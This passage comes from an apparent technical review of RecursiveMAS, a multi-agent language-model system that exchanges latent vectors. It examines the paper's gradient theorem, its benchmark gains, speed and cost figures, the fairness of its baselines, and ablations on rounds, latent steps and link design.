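$$\|J_{\text{text}}\| = p_1 p_2\,\|e_1 - e_2\|\,\|u_1 - u_2\|$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the tokens' input embeddings and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the vectors that score them. If both distances were 10, the confident case would give 0.0099 × 10 × 10 = 0.99, and the signal would hardly fade at all. Whether it vanishes in a real model depends on these distances as well as on confidence.

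### Averaged embeddings are not text

An agent that writes text passes on only the token it picks. A tiny change in its hidden state almost always leaves that choice unchanged, so the derivative is zero whether or not the model is confident. Ordinary backpropagation therefore can't carry a training signal through written text, and showing this doesn't require a theorem about entropy.

The function in Theorem 4.1 avoids the problem by never choosing a token, but this means it doesn't describe agents passing text. *J-Comm* (2026), a study of communication between language models, classifies turning a model's scores into an input embedding as continuous reasoning, because the model doesn't produce a discrete token. The theorem therefore compares two ways of passing vectors. It gives a reason to prefer a RecursiveLink to averaged embeddings when training a whole loop from its final answer.

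The mathematical argument for trainability doesn't show that agents that communicate in text are hard to train, since some training methods send no error signal through the text. One is to give each agent its own target. Zou and colleagues mention that Motwani and colleagues trained agents separately on role-specific responses in 2024, and the target plans in Zou and colleagues' own study could serve the same purpose. However, a planner trained separately learns to match its target plan and gets no signal about whether the plan helped the solver, which training through the whole loop is meant to provide.

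### How the link carries the signal

A RecursiveLink adds a correction to the hidden state, so its derivative is

$$J = I + W_2\,\Sigma'\,W_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the signal back unchanged, and the rest comes from the correction. $\Sigma'$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the GELU function. Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound on the norm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

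$$\|J\| \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

For a width of 2,560 and a probability of 99%, the square root is 0.04, so the norm would be at least about 0.96.

The proof in the appendix does not establish this. It starts from the fact that the norm of $J$ can differ from 1 by no more than the norm of the correction, and then bounds the correction by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + 1$$

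If the constant is 1, subtracting this from 1 gives −0.04, and a larger constant makes the result more negative. A norm is never negative, so a negative lower bound adds no information. The theorem's final line omits the "+ 1". The term can't be dropped either, because Zou and colleagues assume Kaiming initialisation, a standard way of choosing random starting weights, which gives the correction a norm of more than 2.

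A different argument supports the inequality. The norm of a $d \times d$ matrix is at least the absolute value of its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by $d$. The identity has trace $d$, and the correction's trace is usually within a few units of zero because it is a sum of random terms that mostly cancel. For $d = 2{,}560$, this puts the norm of $J$ above roughly 0.998. The stated lower bound is therefore true for a newly initialised link, even though the published proof fails.

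The bound is also less informative than it looks, because the norm describes only the direction that the matrix stretches most. The invented two-number link from the earlier example, with $h = (2, 1)$, has the derivative

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.08 & 1.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.92 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its norm is above 1, at 1.42, but it shrinks a signal in the least favourable direction to 12% of its size. If the information the planner needed lay in that direction, a single handover would lose most of it.

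A lower bound also doesn't rule out the opposite problem, an exploding gradient, in which the signal grows so large that training becomes unstable. Zou and colleagues describe the link's gradients as "near constant", with a norm close to 1, but their assumptions imply growth. With Kaiming weights, the correction adds a vector roughly at right angles to the signal and 1 to 1.5 times as long. A typical signal therefore grows by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8 at each link, or between 16 and roughly 100 over eight handovers. Training programs often cap the size of the signal, so this growth need not ruin training, but the theorem doesn't show that the signal is stable.

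### From one new link to the whole loop

The theorem assumes that a link still has its random starting weights, which training changes. The inner links are trained before the outer links, so the assumption never holds for them in the full loop. It can hold for the outer links only at the start of their training.

It also sets $W_3$, the matrix that converts between models, to the identity. This is impossible when the models differ in width, as the planner and critic do in the larger system. It is possible when the models have the same width, but in the released code $W_3$ is an ordinary trainable layer, which starts with random values unless the training script changes them.

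The released code also differs from the theorem's formula by including layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries. The signal passing back through the layer is divided by the same number, so a spread of 10 would shrink it to about a tenth, apart from any rescaling the layer learns. The theorem's result therefore doesn't carry over directly to the links that people can download.

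The theorem's largest omission is the models. Between the solver's answer and the planner's first latent thoughts, the signal crosses a frozen language model between every two links, and each model has its own derivative. If every model halved the signal, it would fade even with perfect links. The text loop has the same models in the same places, so the theorem may still be right about which kind of link is better, but it can't show that the signal reaches the first round at a useful strength.

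The signal can also be weak before it reaches any link. Seddik and Fard point out that an agent can solve many questions largely on its own. The loss on those questions is already close to its minimum, so training on them does little to improve how the links pass on the previous agent's work. For instance, if the solver gives a correct token a probability of 99% without help, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score has a magnitude of only 0.01.

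The signal must then pass back through the solver's output layer. In experiments with language models, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) found that 95–99% of the training signal is lost at this layer, with much of it turning into random noise. RecursiveMAS crosses an output layer only once, at the final answer, whereas a loop of averaged embeddings would cross one at every handover. This difference supports Zou and colleagues' choice of link. But because of the loss at that one crossing, a signal that is large enough for training may still contain little useful information, and a bound on its norm doesn't rule this out.

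Neither mathematical result depends on whether the agents' answers are right. Both would hold even if the training problems came with wrong answers, or if the third round always spoiled a correct solution from the second. The practical case for training through the links therefore rests mainly on whether the trained system performs well. A strong error signal lets training adjust the early rounds, but only tests on new questions can show whether the later rounds correct mistakes.

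## Benchmark experiments on accuracy, speed and cost

### The tests and the competing systems

Zou and colleagues tested RecursiveMAS on nine benchmarks, though they did not test any single arrangement of the agents on all nine. Three benchmarks cover mathematics: MATH500, whose problems range from algebra to probability, and AIME2025 and AIME2026, which each contain 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MedQA consists of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. LiveCodeBench and MBPP+ test the ability to write working programs. HotpotQA and Bamboogle contain questions that require finding and combining several facts.

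A script did most of the scoring, comparing numbers and multiple-choice letters with the correct answers and running the generated programs on test cases. The large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B judged whether answers to the search questions were right. Zou and colleagues report averages over five runs, in which the accuracy of RecursiveMAS had an average standard deviation of 0.41 points. That figure measures only the variation between runs on the same questions, not how much a score depends on which questions are in the benchmark.

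The two AIME contests use a more lenient score called Pass@10. A system makes ten attempts at each problem and gets credit if at least one is right. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of getting credit. A system could score 86.7% on Pass@10 with as few as 8.7% of its attempts correct. It also gets credit when a user who doesn't know the answer may be unable to tell which attempt is right.

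The main comparison tested the larger planner-critic-solver system, run for three rounds, against six baselines. Two are the solver's model, Qwen3.5-4B, working alone after training on the same problems. One was trained with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, and the other with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and further models combine their answers. TextGrad improves a system through written feedback from a language model. The last two are the looped language model LoopLM and the text loop, which Zou and colleagues call Recursive-TextMAS.

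| Accuracy (%) | Single model, LoRA | Single model, full fine-tuning | Mixture-of-Agents | TextGrad | LoopLM | Text loop | RecursiveMAS | Gain over best baseline (points) | Gain over best baseline (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 2.2 | 2.6% |
| AIME2025 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 13.4 | 18.3% |
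| AIME2026 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 10.0 | 13.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.0 | 62.8 | 47.6 | 62.5 | 48.1 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 3.4 | 5.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.4 | 38.6 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 24.9 | 38.7 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 7.8% |
| MedQA | 76.1 | 77.0 | 57.5 | 77.2 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 2.1 | 2.7% |

### What the 8.3% measures

The paper's headline figure of 8.3% is the average of the relative gains:

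$$\frac{2.6 + 18.3 + 13.0 + 5.4 + 7.8 + 2.7}{6} = \frac{49.8}{6} = 8.3$$

In percentage points, the average gain is smaller:

$$\frac{2.2 + 13.4 + 10.0 + 3.4 + 3.1 + 2.1}{6} = \frac{34.2}{6} = 5.7$$

Zou and colleagues mention the 8.3% alongside all nine benchmarks, but it covers only these six.

Most of the 8.3% average gain comes from the two AIME contests. Each has only 30 problems, so leads of 13.4 and 10.0 points amount to four and three problems. The 2.2-point lead on MATH500 amounts to 11 problems out of 500. Because the average weights all benchmarks equally, the 60 AIME problems account for nearly two-thirds of the gain. Across the other four benchmarks, the average relative gain is (2.6 + 5.4 + 7.8 + 2.7) / 4 = 4.6%, or 2.7 points.

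RecursiveMAS's four-problem lead on AIME2025 could be luck. Suppose it solved every problem that the best baseline solved, plus four more. If the two systems were equally good, each of those four problems would be equally likely to be solved by either system alone, and there would be a one in eight chance that one system or the other solved all four. For a lead of seven problems across both contests, the same calculation gives one in 64. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the two results together, but the size of the gain on contest problems remains very uncertain.

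Two features of the scores are unexplained. Every AIME score in the main comparison corresponds to a whole number of problems, which would be unlikely if they were all averages of five runs. The paper's separate comparison of one, two and three rounds includes fractional averages, such as 86.0% on AIME2026, or 25.8 of 30 problems. The two comparisons also give different three-round results for the text loop on GPQA-Diamond, 61.6% and 58.6%. This three-point gap is about as large as the gains on the four benchmarks other than AIME.

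RecursiveMAS came first on all six benchmarks, and Zou and colleagues measured each gain against the best baseline on that benchmark. This is a demanding standard, because a baseline that scores well on one benchmark by luck becomes the comparison there. The improvement over these particular baselines is probably real, at two or three points on most benchmarks and more on contest mathematics.

Across both sizes of the system, RecursiveMAS beat the three-round text loop by an average of 7.2 points, which Zou and colleagues also give as 20.2%. The smaller system's AIME2025 result raises that percentage considerably, because relative percentages can make gains look large when scores are low. Its rise from 18.0% to 34.0% counts as an 89% improvement.

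### Results for the other arrangements

Zou and colleagues compared each of the other three arrangements only with its own agents working alone. They reported the mixture result in points and the others in relative terms.

| Arrangement | Compared with | Figure reported | Average gain in points | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Best specialist on each test | 6.2% | 6.2 | 15.4% |
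| Deliberation | Tool-caller alone | 4.8% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| Distillation | Learner alone | 8.0% | 5.3 | 8.0% |

More than half of the mixture's total gain comes from MedQA, where it scored 61.7%, compared with 48.1% for the science specialist. On the other three tests, it gained between 2.3 and 5.6 points. The comparison leaves out the summarizer, Qwen3.5-2B, which writes the mixture's final answer and belongs to a newer model family than the specialists. If the summarizer could score well on MedQA by itself, the improvement would be weak evidence of how well the specialists work together.

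The deliberation system gained 1.8 to 3.9 points on its four tests. On AIME2026, its score rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, an increase of one problem. The tool-caller alone scored 10 points more than the reflector on that test, so access to tools made a bigger difference than exchanging latent thoughts.

Distillation has the clearest practical use. The system beat the learner on all five tests and closed 57% of the gap between the learner and the expert, while taking about 28% longer than the learner. It was 1.5 times as fast as the expert because the smaller learner writes the long answer, but it scored below the expert on every test, by an average of 4.0 points. The expert alone is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the best answer, and it avoids keeping a second model in memory.

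### Speed and token counts

The 2.4-fold speed-up and the 75.6% reduction in tokens both compare three latent rounds with three text rounds. Across all the tests and both sizes of the system, the text loop's total runtime was 2.5 times as long with three rounds as with one, while RecursiveMAS's was only 29% longer.

But the extra rounds did not raise the text loop's average accuracy, so there is little reason to run it three times. The natural comparison is with a single text round. Three latent rounds took 8% longer than that in total, ranging from 18% less time to 26% more on individual tests. They were also more accurate on every test. By Zou and colleagues' figures, the main benefit of RecursiveMAS over a single-round text team is therefore greater accuracy in about the same time.

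RecursiveMAS's reported token counts also need correcting, because they evidently include only written tokens. They averaged 2,209 with one round, 2,072 with two and 2,110 with three, even though going from one round to three adds six turns in latent space, or 480 latent steps at 80 per turn. If each latent step counted as a token, the three-round token saving would fall from 75.6% to about 68%. A latent step takes almost as much computation as writing a token, so runtime is a better measure of computation than the reported token counts.

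Huawei's openJiuwen Team (2026), in *From Recursion to Convolution*, reran the smaller system and the text loop on different hardware. At three rounds, the team measured speed-ups of 1.8 times on MATH500 and 2.9 times on MBPP+, close to the original 2.2 and 2.9. The accuracy results matched the original less closely. On MATH500, three latent rounds took 18% longer than one text round and scored the same 71.4%, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 77.8% against 71.9%. On MBPP+, three latent rounds scored 32.1% against 30.4% for one text round and took 16% less time. The Huawei team was testing a rival method and appears to have used the downloadable links, which may be weaker than the ones behind the original results. The rerun is therefore better evidence for the speed-up than against the accuracy gain.

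### Training cost

Zou and colleagues estimate that training RecursiveMAS cost $4.27, compared with $6.64 for LoRA and $9.67 for full fine-tuning. Peak memory use was 15.3 gigabytes, against 21.7 and 41.4.

Recursive Multi-Agent Systems describes the memory figure as "per-agent", and it can hardly cover the whole system. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the three models' 11 billion parameters would take up 22 gigabytes before training started. It is less clear whether the $4.27 training cost is also per agent. If it is, training all three would cost about $12.81, more than fully fine-tuning the single model. The estimate is based on GPU time during training, so it probably excludes the cost of running the 397-billion-parameter model that wrote the target plans.

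A few dollars of training cost should rarely determine which system to use. Answering questions costs money for as long as the system is in use, and RecursiveMAS has to run three models for each question.

### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

For LoopLM, Zou and colleagues used Ouro-2.6B, a looped model with its own pretraining and about 60% as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, although they say all the methods in the main comparison used "identical backbone models". An identical looped model was probably not available, but the comparison with LoopLM still can't separate the effect of looping agents from the effect of using different models.

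Other baselines look weak for different reasons. Mixture-of-Agents scored 57.5% on MedQA, although Qwen3.5-4B, presumably one of its members, scored 77.9% alone when Zou and colleagues tested it as the learner. The model was apparently unmodified, yet it also outscored every MedQA baseline in the main comparison, including its own two fine-tuned versions. On the four tests with results for both the original and fine-tuned models, full fine-tuning changed accuracy by no more than 1.4 points and LoRA lowered it on three, so beating the fine-tuned models was not much harder than beating the original.

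This comparison combines results from different experiments. The runtimes are totals for the four tests and are only roughly comparable because Zou and colleagues used two types of graphics processor.

| System | AIME2026 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MedQA | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B alone | 76.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 77.9 | 12,363 |
| Text loop, one round | 76.7 | 61.5 | 38.5 | 76.1 | 21,955 |
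| RecursiveMAS, three rounds | 86.0 | 66.2 | 42.8 | 79.3 | 24,359 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 90.0 | 72.7 | 46.2 | 86.0 | 23,507 |

The text loop did no better than its solver working alone and took nearly twice as long, so it is a weak baseline for RecursiveMAS. The 9-billion-parameter model that Zou and colleagues used as the expert in the distillation system is a much stronger one. By itself, it beat the three-agent RecursiveMAS team on all four tests by 3.4 to 6.7 points, in about the same time and with fewer parameters than the team's three models combined. The finding that RecursiveMAS improves on its solver still holds, but anyone with the hardware to run the team would have got better answers on these tests from the single larger model.

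RecursiveMAS took about twice as long as its solver alone, so a fair test would give the solver twice its usual computing time. The solver could use the extra time to reason at greater length, but Zou and colleagues prevented this. They ran the Qwen models in instruct mode, which skips extended written reasoning, and limited answers to 2,000 tokens on MATH500 and 4,000 on the science, medical and programming tests. The same settings applied to the Qwen models inside RecursiveMAS, so they didn't directly favor it. But the experiments don't show whether latent thoughts would still help a solver that can reason at length in text.

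Extra time could also be used for self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Twice the solver's time allows only two answers, too few for a majority vote, and a vote of five would take about two and a half times as long as RecursiveMAS. Voting is therefore a less obvious alternative to RecursiveMAS than to text-based teams, which spend far more time on their messages. Zou and colleagues tested neither voting nor longer reasoning.

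Comparing a team with a single model also doesn't show which part of the team's design helps. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this question for LatentMAS, the untrained predecessor of RecursiveMAS, by adding a control that kept the earlier agents' prompts but removed their latent thoughts. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 77.1% for a single agent, 79.2% with the extra prompts and 72.9% with both the prompts and the latent thoughts. On the elementary mathematics benchmark, the full system beat the single agent, but the prompts alone did slightly better. RecursiveMAS trains its links, so its latent thoughts may be more useful, but a lead over a single model doesn't show that they caused it.

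### Agent teams and single models at equal budgets

Much of the research on agent teams from 2025 and 2026 concerns whether they beat single models because they cooperate or because they use more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports results for 23 small models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. Compared with a vote over nine independent answers, which uses a similar amount of computation, debate had no advantage on mathematics or general knowledge and scored 2.3 points lower on common-sense questions.

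Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found similar results with larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested six methods that design agent teams automatically. A simple vote over five answers usually did as well or better, and the teams cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which teams of the two strongest models did better than the vote. On a financial task that divided naturally into parts, a team designed by the researchers did better than the automatically designed ones. Zou and colleagues designed their teams by hand, so the poor results for automatic design don't apply directly to those teams.

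Dividing the work among agents can help even when voting is the better choice overall. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had language models check credit memos against six requirements. For certain defects, a team of three agents with two requirements each caught 8 to 10 percentage points more than one agent checking all six. This was on the three models whose single agent missed any of those defects. But on the two Claude models, running the single agent three times and flagging anything found in any run beat the team on balanced accuracy, which also accounts for false alarms.

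There is a theoretical reason to expect single models to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write $Y$ for the correct answer, $C$ for everything a single model can see and $M$ for the messages that agents compute from $C$. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then gives

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

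where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing a message can lose information about the answer but can't create any. In the ticket problem, the planner's message can't contain a fact about the price that wasn't in the question.

The inequality applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything from $C$, which real models don't do. A message can still help if it contains a calculation that the next model would have got wrong. Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up when a single model makes poor use of a long or confusing context. They tested five team designs on multi-step questions, giving teams and single models the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and the single model 29.0%. With 500, the single model led 39.0% to 38.0%, and at larger budgets it was either the best system or statistically tied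 with the best.

The broadest review is by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), who reanalyzed nine published studies in *PACE*. Teams had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. Against baselines with multiple samples or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so this average doesn't describe the whole field.

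In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from a broad knowledge test, comparing methods that used up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. Voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and Mixture-of-Agents 71.4%. Scores around 70% on 1,000 questions have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so debate's lead over voting may be chance, while Mixture-of-Agents' lead is more credible. Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, but Mixture-of-Agents continued to gain. This result also suggests that the version of Mixture-of-Agents Zou and colleagues tested, which scored below single models on every benchmark, represented the method poorly.

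Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. After testing 260 configurations with standardized tools, prompts and computation, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) concluded that teams help when their coordination suits the structure of the task and do harm otherwise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the agents knew which one it was, because they compromised instead of deferring to it. The distillation version of RecursiveMAS has a similar shortfall, but because its weaker member always writes the answer.

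Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check catches wrong answers, or the agents tend to make different mistakes. In the planner-critic-solver system, every agent gets the same question and nothing checks the answer, so only the third condition could apply. It plausibly does, because the models come from Google, Meta and Alibaba. But making different mistakes may not be enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model, their errors overlapped less, yet voting between them improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

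RecursiveMAS might make better use of such differences, since its agents build on one another's work instead of voting. Testing this would require comparing it with a loop of solver copies, or with one solver looping by itself, using the same training and number of latent steps. Zou and colleagues did not run that comparison for the planner-critic-solver system, but Seddik and Fard have since built a version in which a single solver feeds its latent thoughts back to itself.

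## Controlled tests of what the extra rounds contribute

RecursiveMAS's accuracy could come from the trained links between the agents, the repeated rounds, or both. To measure the effect of repetition, Zou and colleagues ran both sizes of the planner-critic-solver system with one, two and three rounds, and did the same with the text loop. Each average in this table covers six benchmarks.

| Average accuracy (%) | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Change from one to three (points) |
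|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecursiveMAS, smaller | 36.6 | 38.2 | 38.9 | +2.3 |
| RecursiveMAS, larger | 71.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 | +3.1 |
| Text loop, smaller | 33.4 | 32.1 | 31.7 | −1.7 |
| Text loop, larger | 68.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 | −0.4 |

With one round, nothing returns to the planner, so the system does not re-examine its reasoning. RecursiveMAS already leads the text loop by 3.4 points at that stage, averaged over both sizes, and by 7.2 after three rounds. RecursiveMAS's improvement accounts for 2.7 points of the increase, and the text loop's decline accounts for most of the rest. Re-examination therefore explains well under half of the final lead, even if all of RecursiveMAS's improvement comes from it.

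The extra rounds seem to contribute a larger share of the benefit when the comparison is with the solver, Qwen3.5-4B, working alone. On the four benchmarks with results for both, the larger system beat its solver by an average of 2.4 points with one round and 5.0 points with three, so about half of the benefit came with the extra rounds.

### How solid the gain is

Accuracy rose from one round to two, and again from two to three, on every benchmark and for both sizes. The chance of this would be about one in two billion if the number of rounds made no difference and the scores varied independently. But the scores are not independent. The three mathematics benchmarks share their own training set, so a single lucky training run could raise all three scores.

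The gain is also small on most benchmarks. Without the two AIME contests, it averages 2.0 points for the smaller system and 2.2 for the larger. The larger system gained 6.7 points on one AIME contest and 3.3 on the other, which amounts to two more problems solved and one more. The smaller system went from 30.3% to 32.6% on GPQA-Diamond and from 30.3% to 31.7% on MedQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It reasoned successfully on so few of these questions that its results are weak evidence about whether a second pass improves reasoning.

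Other changes can move a score more than two extra rounds do. The project's code page, RecursiveMAS, lists a single-run MedQA score of 82.7% for the larger system, 3.4 points above the paper's three-round average of 79.3%. The extra rounds added only 1.1 points on MedQA, and the paper's repeated runs typically varied by 0.41 points. Retrained links or different settings might explain the higher score.

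The text loop's decline is uneven. With three rounds instead of one, the larger text system gained 1.6 points on MATH500 but lost 2.9 on GPQA-Diamond. Zou and colleagues mention no training that would teach the text agents to use a second round, whereas RecursiveMAS trains its links for one. Part of the contrast may therefore come from training rather than from the use of vectors instead of text. A fairer test would also train the text agents to improve on a previous round's answer.

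### Training for more rounds and running more rounds

RecursiveMAS normally runs for as many rounds as it was trained for, so its one-round and three-round results come from different sets of links. The three-round links were trained over more rounds, and the system also makes more passes over each question, so the 2.7-point improvement combines the effects of both changes.

To separate the effects of training rounds and running rounds, Zou and colleagues varied each independently on the smaller system. They report that running more rounds improved systems trained with fewer, and that training with more rounds raised accuracy across the combinations tested. The best results came from using many rounds in both training and running.

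The improvement from running more rounds is the study's most direct evidence that revisiting helps, because the links stay the same. The last round differs from a one-round run only in that the planner receives the solver's vectors, so any gain in accuracy must come from those vectors.

The solver's vectors might help the planner without containing a solution to revise. Vectors in a prompt can steer a model in a general way, such as towards more careful plans, even if they carry no information about the question. Zou and colleagues do not report a test of this, but researchers could run one by giving the planner the solver's vectors from a different question. If accuracy stayed at its three-round level, the benefit would be general, and describing the agents as reconsidering an earlier attempt would be misleading.

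The improvement from training with more rounds suggests that some of the gain does not come from revisiting. A link that takes part in three rounds affects the answer through several routes, and training adjusts it for all of them at once, which may simply make it a better link. *Recursive Inference Scaling* (2025) studied single models that repeat some of their own computation. With small adapters and some randomness in training, models trained with recursion did better at language modelling even when they ran without it. If RecursiveMAS behaves the same way, a system trained for three rounds would keep part of its advantage when it ran only one.

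### What three rounds show about scaling

Zou and colleagues call the pattern in their grid a "scaling law". In AI research, the term usually means a formula, fitted over a wide range, that predicts performance from a resource such as data or computation. The grid covers only one to three rounds, which is too narrow a range to choose between formulas that make very different predictions.

The larger system's averages of 71.7%, 73.6% and 74.9% fit several curves. If each gain is the same fraction of the one before, accuracy levels off at about 78%. A logarithmic curve through the first two averages misses the third by 0.3 points and keeps rising with every added round. A parabola passes through all three averages, peaks at round five and falls to about 70% by round ten, which is worse than a single round. Even this decline is possible, because the system keeps no earlier result to fall back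 on and any distortion in the vectors can build up from round to round.

The smaller system gained 1.6 points from the second round and 0.8 from the third, which hints at levelling off. The larger system's gains shrank more slowly, from 1.8 points to 1.3. These results support the claim that three rounds were better than one on these benchmarks, but they give little basis for predicting the effect of a fourth or tenth round.

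The term fits *Recursive Inference Scaling* better, because that paper compares models with and without recursion at equal computation and derives formulas for how fast performance improves with more data and what limit it approaches. RecursiveMAS does not equalize computation across different numbers of rounds, since three rounds take longer than one.

### Fewer latent steps

Another experiment varied the number of latent steps in the larger system from 0 to 128 per turn. With 0 steps, the agents pass on almost nothing, at most one vector each by the paper's formula. The last column shows results for the solver's model alone after full fine-tuning.

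| Latent steps per turn | 0 | 16 | 48 | 80 | 128 | Fine-tuned solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (%) | 83.3 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 61.4 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 38.1 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 38.6 |

Without latent steps, the three-agent system does about as well as its solver alone. It scores 83.3% on MATH500, compared with 83.2% for the fine-tuned solver, and nearly matches the unmodified solver's 61.4% and 38.4% on the other two benchmarks. The extra agents and role prompts therefore add nothing by themselves, while the latent thoughts add 3 to 4 points. This is good evidence that trained latent thoughts are useful. Yang, Cheng and colleagues found that LatentMAS, which exchanges latent thoughts without training, was more accurate without them.

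The experiment also helps to rule out the explanation that extra rounds improve scores only because the system computes for longer. Going from 80 to 128 steps makes each latent turn 60% longer, but no score changed by more than 0.2 points. If extra latent computation were enough, the longer turns should have helped too. More rounds seem to add something else, perhaps because a different model works on the vectors at each handover, or because the links were trained for more rounds.

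That inference is less firm because Zou and colleagues do not state how many rounds they used for this experiment, or whether they retrained the links for each number of steps. No setting reached the 88.0% on MATH500 or 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond from the main comparison. The best scores here, 86.9% and 64.5%, are close to the larger system's two-round results of 87.1% and 64.6%, but the LiveCodeBench scores are closer to its three-round result. The experiment also removes latent thoughts from every turn at once, so it measures their total value but not how much the second and third rounds contribute.

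### Simpler links

Zou and colleagues also compared four designs for the links. Each design had one or two layers and either added its output to the original hidden state or replaced that state.

| Link design | MATH500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, replaces hidden state | 84.4 | 63.2 | 40.1 |
| Two layers, replaces hidden state | 85.6 | 64.5 | 40.5 |
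| One layer, added to hidden state | 86.7 | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Two layers, added to hidden state | 88.0 | 66.2 | 42.9 |

Keeping the hidden state raised accuracy by about 2.0 points on average, and adding the second layer raised it by about 1.1. A one-layer link that keeps the hidden state also beat a two-layer link that replaces it on all three benchmarks.

This result says something about why the design works. Suppose the one-layer link is a single matrix $W$ with no GELU function. Adding its output to the hidden state then gives

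$$h + Wh = (I + W)h$$

which is still one matrix times $h$. A link that replaces the hidden state could in principle learn $I + W$ and do exactly the same thing. It scored 1.3 to 2.3 points lower, so the difference must come from how well training finds a good matrix. That fits Zou and colleagues' reason for having the link learn only a correction.

The choice of link made a difference of 3.6 points on MATH500, nearly twice the 1.9 points that two extra rounds added. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the two effects were about the same size. The design of the link that passes vectors between agents therefore matters at least as much as the number of rounds. The figures for the best link may be slightly inflated, since Zou and colleagues compared the designs on the same benchmarks they used for their main results.

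### The projection of 500 answers

To show how the answers change from round to round, Zou and colleagues randomly chose 500 questions from all the subjects they tested. They ran the larger system with one, two and three rounds, then used the solver's table of input embeddings to convert its written answers and the correct answers into numbers. They plotted both sets in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The cloud of generated answers lies visibly apart from the cloud of correct ones after one round, but largely overlaps it after three.

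This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the plot shows how much the two clouds overlap, not whether each answer matches its own question. If the 500 correct answers were shuffled so that almost every question had the wrong one, the clouds would overlap perfectly.

The embeddings are also poor at distinguishing right from wrong. An input embedding depends only on the token, not on the surrounding text. "The answer is 6" and "The answer is 7" differ in one token, so they would be close together, while two correct solutions in different styles could be far apart. The plot also shows only two of the 2,560 directions in the solver's embeddings, and the directions with the most variation may reflect length, format or subject.

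The size of the shift suggests it reflects style more than correctness. The larger system's average accuracy rose by 3.1 points between one round and three. At that rate, only about 16 more of the 500 answers would be correct, too few to move the whole cloud. Many answers probably changed in wording or length, including many that were already correct. Training adjusts the links to make the reference answers more probable, so the system may have learned to write more like them.

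The plot shows only the text that the solver wrote at the end, not latent thoughts, though Zou and colleagues take it as further evidence that latent thoughts carry meaning. The experiment with 0 to 128 latent steps supports that claim much better.

### The example of $2^{24}$

The paper's main example of a corrected mistake is the problem of counting the whole numbers $n$ above 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. In the one-round run, which gave 6 instead of 7, the solver got almost all of the reasoning right. It looked for a power of 2, written $2^m$, whose $n$th power is $2^{24}$:

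$$2^{24} = (2^m)^n = 2^{mn}, \qquad \text{so } mn = 24$$

The solver listed all eight pairs $(m, n)$, from $(1, 24)$ to $(24, 1)$. It then wrote that it would discard the pairs with $n = 1$, but dropped both pairs containing a 1. That removed $n = 24$, which is valid because $2^{24}$ is the 24th power of 2, and left a count of six. In the two-round and three-round runs, the solver listed the divisors directly and counted seven.

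Zou and colleagues present this as self-correction on their project page, but the answers come from separate runs. They also call the first mistake "double-counting", although the solver had left a case out. The method in the one-round run was sound until a slip near the end of the written solution. A model may make such a slip in one attempt and avoid it in the next, because it picks its tokens partly at random.

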